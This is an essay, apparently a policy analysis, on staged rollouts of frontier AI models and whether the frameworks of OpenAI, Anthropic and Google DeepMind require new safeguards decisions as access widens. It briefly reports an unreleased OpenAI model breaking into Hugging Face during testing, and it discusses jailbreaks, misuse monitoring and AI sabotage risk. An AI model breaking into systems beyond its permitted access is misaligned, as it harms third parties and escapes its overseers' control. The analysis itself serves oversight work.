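Developers tend to invite people they already know, who may also have a reason to stay on good terms with them. An outside researcher who embarrasses the company might fear losing access to the next model. Those who get access early can also build products or publish results before anyone else. Solaiman points out that a company that controls access keeps the power to make the critical decisions, even if the restrictions prevent some harm.

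*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report by researchers at Stanford University, proposes that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, choose which people and organisations get early access. Auditors would then have less reason to worry that they would lose their place for reporting unflattering findings, and a more varied group might discover uses that the developer's own contacts would miss. The board could, for example, give access to hospitals that work in Hindi or small software projects with no contacts at the company.

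The board would choose the early users, and the developer could still decide when to admit everyone else. The board's choice would affect that later decision, because much of the evidence would depend on who the early users were. The board would also have to balance variety against safety, because a more representative preview includes more people nobody has vetted closely.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would take more control away from developers by having regulators administer tiers of access. Seger and colleagues advise against unrestricted release of the most capable models, but the paper observes that they, like Solaiman and Shevlane, leave access decisions to the developer. Its proposed tiers would depend on safety and on whether someone wants to learn, explore or do frontier work. The proposal would also limit how capable the model may be in operation.

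A regulator has no product to launch, so it has less reason than the developer to approve a step too easily. But it would need enough staff to check people's stated purposes, which are easy to lie about, and it might know less than the developer about how the model fails. It could also be slow. An application that takes three months wouldn't help a hospital that needs a model to repair its computer systems this week.

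### A head start for defenders

Some newer proposals stage access so that particular people benefit first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this "differential access" and defines it as shaping who can use AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. In one of its scenarios, a developer has an AI agent that finds flaws in open-source software. The developer sets specific goals, then gives the agent to vetted security researchers and open-source developers before a broader release. Trusted-access programmes now put similar ideas into practice.

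Differential access gives other people time to repair their software, whereas OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 to give itself time to learn about the model. A developer could therefore have good reason to wait even if it already knew everything it needed to know about the agent.

Early access helps only if defenders use it. Suppose they find 1,000 flaws in a 60-day head start, each affecting the same number of computers. If volunteers who maintain the software fix 600 of the flaws, and users install those fixes on 70% of the affected computers, the programme removes 42% of the exposure, leaving 58% when attackers get the agent. Another 60 days might help a lot if the remaining fixes are nearly ready, but hardly at all if the maintainers have nobody to write them. The developer would learn more from counting installed fixes than days, and might do more good by paying for maintainers than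 extending the preview.

Waiting is also useful only for a limited time. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that attackers may use open models that are only slightly behind the best ones, steal an advanced model or build their own. Once they do, further restrictions mostly hold back defenders who don't yet have access. A developer could therefore end the stage when enough fixes are in place or when attackers have a similar tool, whichever comes first. The second condition is harder to observe because attackers rarely disclose their capabilities.

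### Evidence, a decision-maker and a stopping rule

A staged rollout can control risk only if somebody knows what evidence the next step requires, who judges that evidence and what result would stop the rollout. The main proposals cover these points unevenly.

| Proposal | Evidence | Who decides | Condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2 | Credibility, detection, signs of misuse, similar models elsewhere | OpenAI | Partners' findings or misuse could change the plan, with no level given |
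| *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* | Monitoring of malicious users, research on harms | Whoever controls the release | A predetermined period of no standard length |
| *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* | Independent audits | A neutral board chooses early users | The board's role concerns who gets early access |
| *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* | Capabilities, dangerous features, weaknesses | The developer | For weights, confidence that systemic risk is minimal |
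| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Faults found in use, data for setting access controls | The developer | Growing confidence in the system's safety |
| *Asymmetry by Design* | Goals that the developer sets beforehand | The developer | Broader release follows defenders' early access |
| *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* | The user's purpose and safety | Regulators | Tiers of access and a ceiling on capability |

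Most of these proposals are clearer about what to study than about what result would be good enough. When they do give a condition, it is often that the developer is confident, which outsiders cannot check and executives may feel more readily as a launch date approaches. None of the proposals in the table sets a numerical threshold of evidence for widening access to a hosted model. They support gradual release, usually because it lets developers decide again, but they don't establish that every step needs its own safeguards decision.

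A more definite rule would not be hard to write. A developer could require 1,000 serious attacks without a success before ending a preview. The head of safety could be able to stop the launch, and a single working jailbreak could pause it until engineers have fixed the fault and testers have made another 1,000 attempts. People could dispute the numbers, but outsiders could at least see whether the company had followed its own rule.

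Staging is most useful when a developer's other precautions are unreliable, or when a new model is much more capable than anything already available. If tests before release reliably found every dangerous ability, and filters and monitoring stopped all misuse, a small first stage would add little safety. A developer releasing a slightly better chatbot could reasonably use less staging than one releasing a model that can break into computer networks.

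A fixed rule can also become outdated while a developer is trying to meet it. If OpenAI had refused to publish the full GPT-2 until a detector was 99.9% accurate, it would not have published it in November 2019. By then, anyone could download the models from Brown and Salesforce, so the refusal would have prevented little misuse and kept the full model from researchers who wanted to study it. A stopping rule therefore needs to specify who can revise it when circumstances change, and to require that person to record the reason.

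## Does OpenAI's framework require a new decision at each step?

When more people get access to a model, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a new safeguards decision only if that step makes OpenAI's earlier reports on the model unsuitable. This comes close to a material-change rule. How strict it is depends on a few phrases in section 3.2 and on what OpenAI wrote in the model's first Safeguards Report.

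The phrases come from version 2 of the framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025 and is now rewriting. In its August 2026 post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI pointed to early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level and to a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, as Constantin reported. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) also mentions that OpenAI was preparing another version.

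OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, so version 2 is still the one to read. In version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. But OpenAI linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version when it put Astra at that level in September. Neither development that prompted the rewrite was a wider release that went wrong, so the new version may leave section 3.2 mostly unchanged.

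### What section 3.2 covers

Under section 3.2, the framework applies to a "new or updated deployment" if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses that threshold's risks. The first condition excludes many ordinary products. For example, if a small chatbot model is nowhere near the High level, OpenAI can release it to everyone at once without asking the Safety Advisory Group.

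For a more dangerous model, the condition about existing reports matters most. Suppose OpenAI has written a Safeguards Report on biological risk for a preview with 500 testers and now wants to admit subscribers. It fits the rest of the framework better to treat that report as addressing the risk only among the 500 testers, because OpenAI wants each report to explain how severe harm could happen "for the given deployment" and how much risk remains in it. The framework could also be read as requiring nothing new, since a report on biological risk already exists.

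OpenAI also gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers. The most relevant is a significant change in the "deployment conditions" of an existing model that makes the Safeguards Report or the Capabilities Report (which contains the results of tests for dangerous abilities) "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples of such a change are fine-tuning, releasing weights and significant new features, all of which change what people can do with the model. OpenAI does not mention the size of the audience, the price or the region.

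The list begins with "e.g.", so OpenAI may not have left these out on purpose, and other parts of the framework suggest that the choice of users is also a deployment condition. If the Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards inadequate, it can recommend "alternative deployment conditions", and a smaller or better-vetted audience would be an obvious one. In an appendix, OpenAI lists "access conditions" that vary between users as a possible safeguard. Its examples include fine-tuning and the release of weights, which also appear in section 3.2. If limiting the audience is a deployment condition, removing the limit changes that condition.

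The framework does make one requirement depend on scale. Before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI does not specify how large that deployment must be, and the framework has no similar rule for the number of outside users.

The Capabilities Report usually still holds when a model reaches a wider audience, because OpenAI tests the model at its most capable settings, using a version that almost never refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. But OpenAI adapts these tests to the access it expects to give, so a report written for a model without fine-tuning may be out of date once customers can fine-tune it. When only the audience changes, the Safeguards Report is the one that may need review.

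### One decision for each proposed deployment

The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough for "the proposed deployment". For each safeguard, OpenAI staff choose a measure of how well it works and a threshold it should meet. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest changes.

OpenAI does not define where one deployment ends and the next begins. If a product team proposes only a preview, a later launch to subscribers is a new proposal. But the team could instead ask the group for a single approval covering a preview in March, a launch to subscribers in May and a free tier in July. This would be reasonable if the Safeguards Report covered whether the filter and the reviewers could handle the free users. If the report covered only the preview and mentioned the later dates in passing, OpenAI could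 still say that the group had assessed the proposed deployment.

Reusing safeguards from an earlier deployment saves work but doesn't replace the decision. The framework, though, requires that decision only if the step falls within section 3.2. In that case, the group has to judge whether an old filter is good enough for free users.

A decision made in March could be too lenient by July, but it could also be too strict. The group considers models from other companies that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence of their safeguards. If a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards between March and July, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and the weaker safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor,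 and share information to support its claim that it is.

### What happens to the three claims

OpenAI wants at least one of three claims to hold for every plausible known way that malicious users could cause severe harm: robustness (users can't get dangerous help), usage monitoring (OpenAI catches malicious users in time) or trust-based access (the users are trustworthy). Some of these claims hold up better than others when more people get access.

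Robustness results carry over best to a wider release, because the model refuses new users as readily as testers. However, one measure OpenAI suggests is how often expert attackers succeed with given resources. A model that resists one expert for two days might not resist a thousand people for two months, so the earlier result may not be enough for a much larger audience.

Possible tests of usage monitoring include measuring how quickly reviewers respond, how long engineers take to fix a known jailbreak, and how many accounts an attacker can open without detection. More users can make all three worse, as with the overloaded review team in the earlier example.

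Approval based on trust in the users is the hardest to extend to a wider release. Suppose the 500 testers are biosecurity researchers, and expert attackers hired by OpenAI get past the model's refusals in 30 of 100 attempts. The group could still approve the preview because it trusts the testers not to attack the model. If OpenAI then admits 2 million subscribers, the refusals are no easier to get past than before, but nobody can vouch for the new users. OpenAI would have to improve the refusals or show that monitoring catches the attacks that get through.

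OpenAI counts gradually widening access as a safeguard. It also lists gradual widening, "with careful monitoring to detect instances of abuse", as a way to measure whether trust-based access works. OpenAI would then learn whether a wider group is trustworthy partly by letting it in. This can work if somebody studies the monitoring results before admitting the next group, but OpenAI does not name widening as an event that sends a deployment back to the Safety Advisory Group.

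A plan to admit more people does not show that they can be trusted. A product team would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that the first report covers all the later groups because that report included gradual widening as a safeguard.

### The five kinds of step

The table applies section 3.2 to a model at the High level for biology that already has a Safeguards Report. The answers are interpretations of OpenAI's wording, which the company may read differently.

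| Step | Does it trigger a new determination? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted to unvetted users | Clearly | Whether the report relied on the vetting, as it almost certainly did |
| Limited preview to general availability | Clearly, if the report relied on who the testers were | Whether OpenAI wrote the first report for the general public |
| Paid to free | Arguably | Reliance on payment records, or on a number of flags that staff can read |
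| API to consumer app | Arguably | New features, or reliance on business customers to control their own users |
| One region to another | Usually not | Whether filters and reviewers work in the new languages |

The case for a new decision is clearest when OpenAI stops vetting users. OpenAI lists policies that "limit access to higher capabilities to trusted actors" as a safeguard, so ending the vetting removes one that the report relied on. OpenAI would have had little reason to vet users if it had considered the function safe for everyone.

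The end of a preview can be equally clear, but a developer might limit access for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of computing power. If the Safeguards Report already assumed that anyone could use the model, general availability would not undermine it, and OpenAI could widen access without a new determination.

The move from paid to free access is harder to classify because OpenAI never mentions price. It does mention identity checks, including checks that stop a banned person from opening new accounts in large numbers. Free accounts undermine the report if it relied on payment records for this purpose, but they may change little if it relied only on refusals that withstood serious attacks.

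Free users might also get a distilled copy of the model. OpenAI's examples in section 3.2 include distilled models only if they have "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", so they don't cover a less capable copy with weaker refusals. Releasing such a copy should still count as an updated deployment, because the refusal tests in the old Safeguards Report were run on the original model.

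OpenAI lists "trusted customer relationships" among its safeguards, so moving from an API to a consumer app matters if the report relied on business customers. The case for a new determination is stronger if the app also lets the model browse the web or control a computer, since these are probably significant new features. Moving from an app to an API that allows fine-tuning is a change that OpenAI explicitly names.

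Expanding to a new region is the step least likely to trigger a determination. A launch in New Zealand after one in Australia would change almost nothing in the report. A launch in the Philippines could be different if OpenAI had tested its filter only in English and nobody on the review team reads Tagalog. The framework does not mention languages, so somebody at OpenAI would have to notice the problem and explain why the old report no longer applies.

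### Small steps and who notices them

Section 3.2 deals fairly well with a developer that admits users in small batches. Someone applying it should compare the new conditions with the existing report rather than with the previous batch. If the report was based on at most 5,000 flags a day, the batch that brings the total to 5,001 undermines the report, however small that batch is. The word "significant" still leaves room for argument, because a product team could say that no single batch was a significant change.

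Growth among existing subscribers is different because it involves no new or updated deployment. But OpenAI also commits that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. A growing backlog of unread flags would be such evidence. This commitment applies without a launch, but it may take effect only after the safeguards have begun to fail.

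When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides, but only if someone asks it to. The team behind a free tier may never ask if it is confident that the old report still applies. The group's chair makes any final decisions needed, and OpenAI's leaders appoint both the chair and the members, who serve renewable one-year terms. This gives the group some independence from a product team, but much less from the executives who want the launch.

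Other employees offer a partial check. OpenAI lets any employee report a possible violation of the framework, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer who knows that the review team is overloaded could use the summary to see whether the original decision assumed the team could handle its workload.

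It is also hard to tell when a report stops applying if it never stated how safe the deployment had to be. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent critique, calls version 2 clearly better than the previous version but says its safeguards sections generally don't state a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

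This is a serious weakness for later steps, because a report that only expresses confidence contains no specific claim that wider access could prove wrong. OpenAI asks staff to set a threshold for each safeguard, which could avoid the problem if, for example, a filter had to stop 99% of test attacks. However, the framework doesn't specify how high those thresholds should be.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

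In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, written with Californian and European law in mind. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer framework has a lower threshold for harm, including risks that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A wider launch could therefore matter under the newer framework even if the potential harm fell far below the older one's definition of severe harm.

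Under the newer framework, OpenAI considers the model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards. It also records the conditions that could make its reasoning fail. Before a preview begins, OpenAI could list admitting people it has not vetted as one of those conditions, so that admitting them would trigger a new decision. But the framework does not require OpenAI to include wider access in the list, or to publish the list.

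The framework is more explicit about when to update a Model Report, the document in which OpenAI records its risk assessment and safeguards. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, a serious incident, and uses of the model or integrations into OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk. A free tier could fall under the last example if it brought in many hostile users.

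OpenAI completes a new risk assessment and then updates the report. In this passage, it sets no deadline and does not promise to finish the assessment before a wider launch. The Preparedness Framework is stricter on this point because it requires the safeguards for a covered model at the High level to be sufficient before deployment.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

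- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

The first exemption is poorly suited to staged rollouts. If OpenAI gives an unchanged model to 500 testers in March, 2 million subscribers in May and 50 million free users in July, the September check can end without an update, because the model can do no more than it could in March. The trigger for materially undermined reasoning would still apply, but someone would have to notice that it had been met. The second exemption is also generous, since people may keep using the older model for months after OpenAI releases its successor.

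Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations to see whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. It might do so when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. A lighter evaluation would suit many small steps in a rollout. Before a launch in the Philippines, for instance, OpenAI could translate 1,000 harmful requests into Tagalog and count how many its filter misses, which might take a few days. But these evaluations are optional, so a busy team could skip them.

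### Reviews between stages

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted on 18 November 2026, contains a firmer rule. OpenAI requires a safety review whenever a model advances from research to internal deployment or from internal to external deployment, so nobody has to decide first whether the change is significant. Between these stages, OpenAI therefore follows something like an every-step rule.

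The requirement is much less useful for later steps. Giving a model to outside testers, subscribers or free users is external deployment in each case, so the requirement would not by itself lead to a review when access widens from one group to the next.

Another sentence in the post may apply more widely. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether its protections are sufficient for "the model's capabilities and access". If "access" means the people who can use the model, an evaluation for 500 testers is out of date once 2 million subscribers join. But the word may refer to what the model itself can reach, such as the internet or a user's files. OpenAI uses it this way when discussing limits on what models "can access and do" during research. On that reading, giving the model a web browser would call for a new evaluation, while admitting millions of people might not.

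The post also doesn't make clear whether the Safety Advisory Group always takes part. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, whereas under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework the group reviews every deployment in scope. The difference could exist only because the November post also covers routine decisions during research. If "may be reviewed" applies to releases as well, a product team could pass a safety review for a wider launch without the group seeing it.

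## What do the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers require?

Anthropic's July 2026 policy ties its risk assessments to a schedule and to how capable a model is. It does not name wider access as a reason for a new assessment. Google DeepMind's framework also starts from capability, as do those of most other developers that have one. The frameworks differ in how they treat a model that has already crossed a capability threshold and then reaches more people.

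### Anthropic's two triggers

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has launched anything. The report covers every model in public use on a chosen "coverage date", as well as some models that only employees use. For each threat, Anthropic analyses how much risk remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. A Risk Report therefore resembles a safeguards determination, except that it covers all the company's public models together instead of one launch.

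The second trigger is the public deployment of a model that is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis for such a model. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes work, and the automation of research. Later steps in a rollout don't set off this trigger, because by then Anthropic has already analysed the model.

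Suppose Anthropic had developed the hypothetical model described earlier, with a vetted preview in March, a launch to subscribers in May and a free tier in July. The policy doesn't define "publicly deploy", so it is unclear whether the March preview counts. If it does, Anthropic publishes its analysis while the identity checks are still in place and needs no new one for the subscriber launch or the free tier. If it doesn't, Anthropic publishes the analysis in May, when the checks are gone and testers have already used the model for two months, and still needs no new one for the free tier. Anthropic has a similar clause for models it deploys internally, but it covers sabotage and automated research, not weapons.

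The next Risk Report would cover the free tier, but that could take almost seven months. A report's coverage date can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic chose 15 July as the coverage date and published on 14 August, it wouldn't have to cover a free tier that opened on 16 July until the next report, due by 14 February. Anthropic may include more recent information in a report, but it doesn't promise that this information will be complete.

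A calendar rule has one advantage over the every-step and material-change rules, because it can catch growth in the number of users between steps. Anthropic has to reassess the remaining risk within six months even if nobody has launched anything. OpenAI's six-monthly check under its newer framework is weaker here, because OpenAI can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't changed. Anthropic has no such exemption. However, its policy doesn't list the number of users among the facts a Risk Report must contain, so staff would have to treat growth as one of the "additional relevant factors" the policy mentions.

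### When a safeguard changes

Part of Anthropic's policy works like a material-change rule. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits either to keep to that description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It also promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. For example, if a report describes identity checks on a model's users, Anthropic should report dropping them.

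Anthropic can usually report the change in its next Risk Report, which may come out months after the launch. A new decision under the material-change rule is most useful before the new users get access. Anthropic's commitment guarantees that the public will eventually hear about a noteworthy change, but it doesn't require anyone with the power to stop the launch to consider the change first.

The commitment also concerns what Anthropic does more than how well those measures work. If the Risk Report described only a team that reviews flagged requests, the description would still be accurate after a free tier launched and there were more flags than the team could read. The problem would be much easier to notice if the report also gave the team's capacity and the expected number of flags.

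Anthropic does have a broader standard that could apply to the free users. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that access to their products won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously, so in principle the argument has to hold for each new audience. But it says this is an expectation that it can't guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. The policy doesn't require staff to check the argument on the day a free tier opens.

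If Anthropic deploys certain risky models to its own employees between two Risk Reports, its policy requires the next report to discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The policy has no equivalent requirement for decisions to give outsiders wider access. Adding one would take little extra work, since the company already has the staff and already writes the reports. The review would still come after the fact, but executives might take more care over a launch if they knew they would have to defend it in public a few months later.

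### Who decides and what Anthropic publishes

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) approve each Risk Report and decide whether "any downstream deployment or development plans" are acceptable. Under this wording, they could approve a preview, a subscription launch and a free tier in a single decision. That would be reasonable if the report had examined the safeguards for the free users.

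The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive the report after the two executives approve it. The board and the Trust must approve it themselves only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers' models already create.

The Responsible Scaling Officer has two other duties that could matter when access widens. The officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, which might include opening a free tier, although Anthropic doesn't specify which decisions are relevant. The officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, such as a large agreement to offer a model through another company's cloud service. A free tier in Anthropic's own app could reach far more people without any contract to review.

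Anthropic publishes a version of each Risk Report and discloses where it has removed information. At least 200 employees receive the full text. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. Anthropic's duty to publish is firmer than OpenAI's promise to inform the public about "major deployments", because Anthropic can't avoid it by deciding that a launch is minor. But because the reports come out only every few months, outsiders can rarely learn from them what the company considered before a particular step.

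### Capability is harder to observe than access

A capability trigger works only if people can tell when a model has reached the capability, and this can be uncertain. METR had extensive access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

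Anthropic later decided that it had met its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI roughly doubling the pace of AI progress, and announced this in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, dated 9 November, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since the system card covers a single model and the filing covers the company's overall progress, but they could have given readers different impressions of whether the threshold had been met.

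Wider access is much easier to observe than a change in capability. When a developer opens a free tier, for example, the date is public. People could still disagree about how small an expansion should trigger a decision, but employees and outsiders could check whether the developer had made one before a major launch. This is a practical reason to use access as a trigger, even if capability contributes more to the danger.

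### Anthropic's earlier rule for trusted users

Anthropic's older policy distinguished more clearly between audiences. From October 2024, a model that needed the company's ASL-3 protections, which are stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, had to withstand intensive red-teaming before general access. For internal use, safety testing and access by "sufficiently trusted users", Anthropic required access controls and monitoring. It lists no change to this rule in its next two updates, so the rule presumably still applied under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

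Under this arrangement, a developer can't simply reuse its approval for vetted users when it opens a model to the public. If no one had seriously tried to break the model's refusals, Anthropic would have to test them before giving subscribers access. For this one kind of step, the policy amounted to a material-change rule that specified in advance which change would require a new decision.

It helped much less with later steps. Paying subscribers and free users both have general access, so moving from one group to the other doesn't change the standard. Neither does opening a consumer app or entering a new country. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) keeps a plan from October 2024 under which its Claude.ai app and its API would both use the standard safeguards. This makes sense if those safeguards were strong enough for the app's users from the start, but if Anthropic had tested them mainly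 on how businesses use the API, it could miss problems that appear only in the app.

The same plan explains how vetting and other safeguards can replace each other. A partner that tests the safety of models, for example, might need Anthropic to relax a filter. Anthropic would first judge whether the partner was trustworthy and its work beneficial, and this vetting would act as a "compensating control" for the weaker filter. If Anthropic stopped vetting, it would therefore need to restore the filter or find another substitute. Version 3.4 still allows trusted users to receive exemptions from the filters, but it no longer sets out the separate standards for trusted users and general access.

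Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. The older version committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow all the recommendations alone. This affects staged rollouts because inadequate safeguards used to be a reason not to deploy, whereas Anthropic can now go ahead if it explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It still has separate commitments to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

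### A pause on general release

In late November 2026, Anthropic made a kind of decision about wider access that its policy doesn't require. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company put off the general release of some models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard.

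Here Anthropic treated general release as a separate decision that depends on the safeguards, and was willing to accept what Amodei called "costly delays". The policy permits this, since Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. But the policy doesn't require a separate decision, so a different chief executive, or the same one under more pressure from investors, could release the next model without breaking any rule about access. Anthropic could make its practice more durable by amending the policy to require separate approval for general release and to state how well the misuse systems have to work.

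### Google DeepMind and general availability

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, also starts from a set of capability thresholds. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, a summary of the February 2025 version, calls these critical capability levels and notes that Google must test how close its models are to them. Version 3.1 adds lower levels that Google tracks before a model reaches a critical one. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes these as tiers below Google's red lines for weapons and misalignment.

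The lower levels could help with a staged rollout. If Google learns during a preview that a model is approaching a critical level, it has time to improve the safeguards before giving the public access. The lower levels help less with a model that crossed the critical level before the preview began, because admitting more people doesn't change its level.

In its summary of *The Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind promises to detect when models reach these levels "throughout the model lifecycle", to prepare plans for reducing the risks, and to involve outside parties where required or appropriate. The first promise applies both before and after release. But none of the three mentions who the users are, and detecting a capability again when the model launches to free users wouldn't show whether the filter can cope with them.

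According to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google announced on 30 September that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now and give access only to a restricted group. For a release like this, a framework could require approval of the safeguards before anyone outside the company uses the model, or only before general availability. Under the second rule, the restricted group could use the model before its safeguards were approved.

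If safeguards need approval only before general availability, the approval comes just before one of the largest increases in risk, and the developer can use what it learned from the preview. However, preview users may get the model before anyone has approved the safeguards. The developer can also delay approval by continuing to call a product a preview. For example, a service could stay in preview for a year with 5 million users admitted from a waiting list, almost none of them vetted. The rule also wouldn't cover a free tier that opens six months after general availability, because a model becomes generally available only once.

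If approval is due before the first outside use, it covers preview users, and the developer has no reason to argue about what counts as a "preview". But the executives may approve the safeguards because they trust the first users, which brings back the original problem. Requiring approval at both points would solve this. For Argon, Google would make one decision before September's limited release and another before opening the model to the public. A third would be necessary only if a later step, such as a free tier, undermined the reasons for the second.

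Google's own staff would presumably make these decisions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers the update an improvement overall but calls its new governance section thin. It also finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This is a bigger weakness for later steps than for the first, because journalists and outside testers pay close attention to a new model, but few people will ask who approved its extension to another product six months later.

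### Comparing the frameworks

The table compares the three developers' frameworks. The last row, on how each one treats an unchanged model that reaches more people, involves some interpretation.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a determination? | A new or updated deployment that existing reports don't cover | Three to six months passing, or public release of a significantly more capable model | A model reaching a critical capability level |
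| Is wider access named? | Changed deployment conditions are, but audience size is not | No, though noteworthy changes to safeguards must be reported | Not in its summary of the framework |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Mostly internal judgement |
| What does the public learn? | Information about major deployments, with redactions | A Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions | Limited external accountability, on one independent analysis |
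| Closest rule | Material-change | Material-change, usually reported afterwards, with a regular review | One-time, if only capability leads to a review |

Anthropic is less strict than OpenAI about when a safeguards decision must be made, but more reliable about revisiting it. A developer could combine the two approaches by making a new decision before any step that undermines its last one, and reviewing all its models twice a year in case the number of users has grown. None of the three developers requires a new decision each time it widens access for outside users.

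### Should capability be the trigger?

The developers have a good case for starting with capability. If a model can't give useful help with a weapon, giving it to 50 million people won't change that, and a separate safeguards decision for each new country would waste time. Capability tests also warn the developer before anyone outside the company has access, whereas a trigger based on access takes effect only once the developer plans a launch.

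Some dangers also depend little on the number of customers. A thief who steals a model's weights can misuse them whether the developer had 500 users or 50 million. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is more likely to come from internal use of the company's models than from customers' use. If so, Anthropic has good reason to review a model before its own researchers start relying on it.

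Assessing models too often can also make the assessments less thorough. Anthropic tested its models every three months and later extended the interval to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Requiring a full round of tests for every new region could have the same effect. But a new safeguards decision can often rely on existing tests, so this is a better argument against repeating all the tests than against making a new decision.

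The main objection to using capability alone is that developers judge safeguards for a particular audience. Anthropic's reasoning in May 2025 supports this. Explaining why its security standard did not need to protect against certain insiders, Anthropic described the biological threat as one involving "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". It thought a universal jailbreak, which gets round a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft of the model.

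A preview for 500 people can't produce that threat, which requires large numbers of users. The model is just as capable during the preview as after it, but a decision that covered only the preview would leave out most of the danger the safeguards are meant to prevent.

It therefore makes sense to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards based on its capability. If it needs them, the developer also has to ask whether they are strong enough for the people about to get access. Anthropic could add this to section 3.1 of its policy as a third reason for an off-cycle analysis: a planned release to people the last analysis did not consider. This would nearly always cover opening a vetted preview to the public, but rarely a launch in a neighbouring country.

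## Do laws require a new assessment when access widens?

A legal duty to reassess a model would be harder for developers to drop than a commitment in their own frameworks, which they can rewrite. But the EU's AI Act and three US state laws tie their main duties to a model's first release or to changes in the model itself. A developer that gives more people access to an unchanged model usually has no new duties under the US laws. In the EU, it may have to reassess the model if wider access undermines its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A separate EU law applies to services with very large numbers of users.

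### The first release under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The law presumes the risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. A company is the provider if it develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

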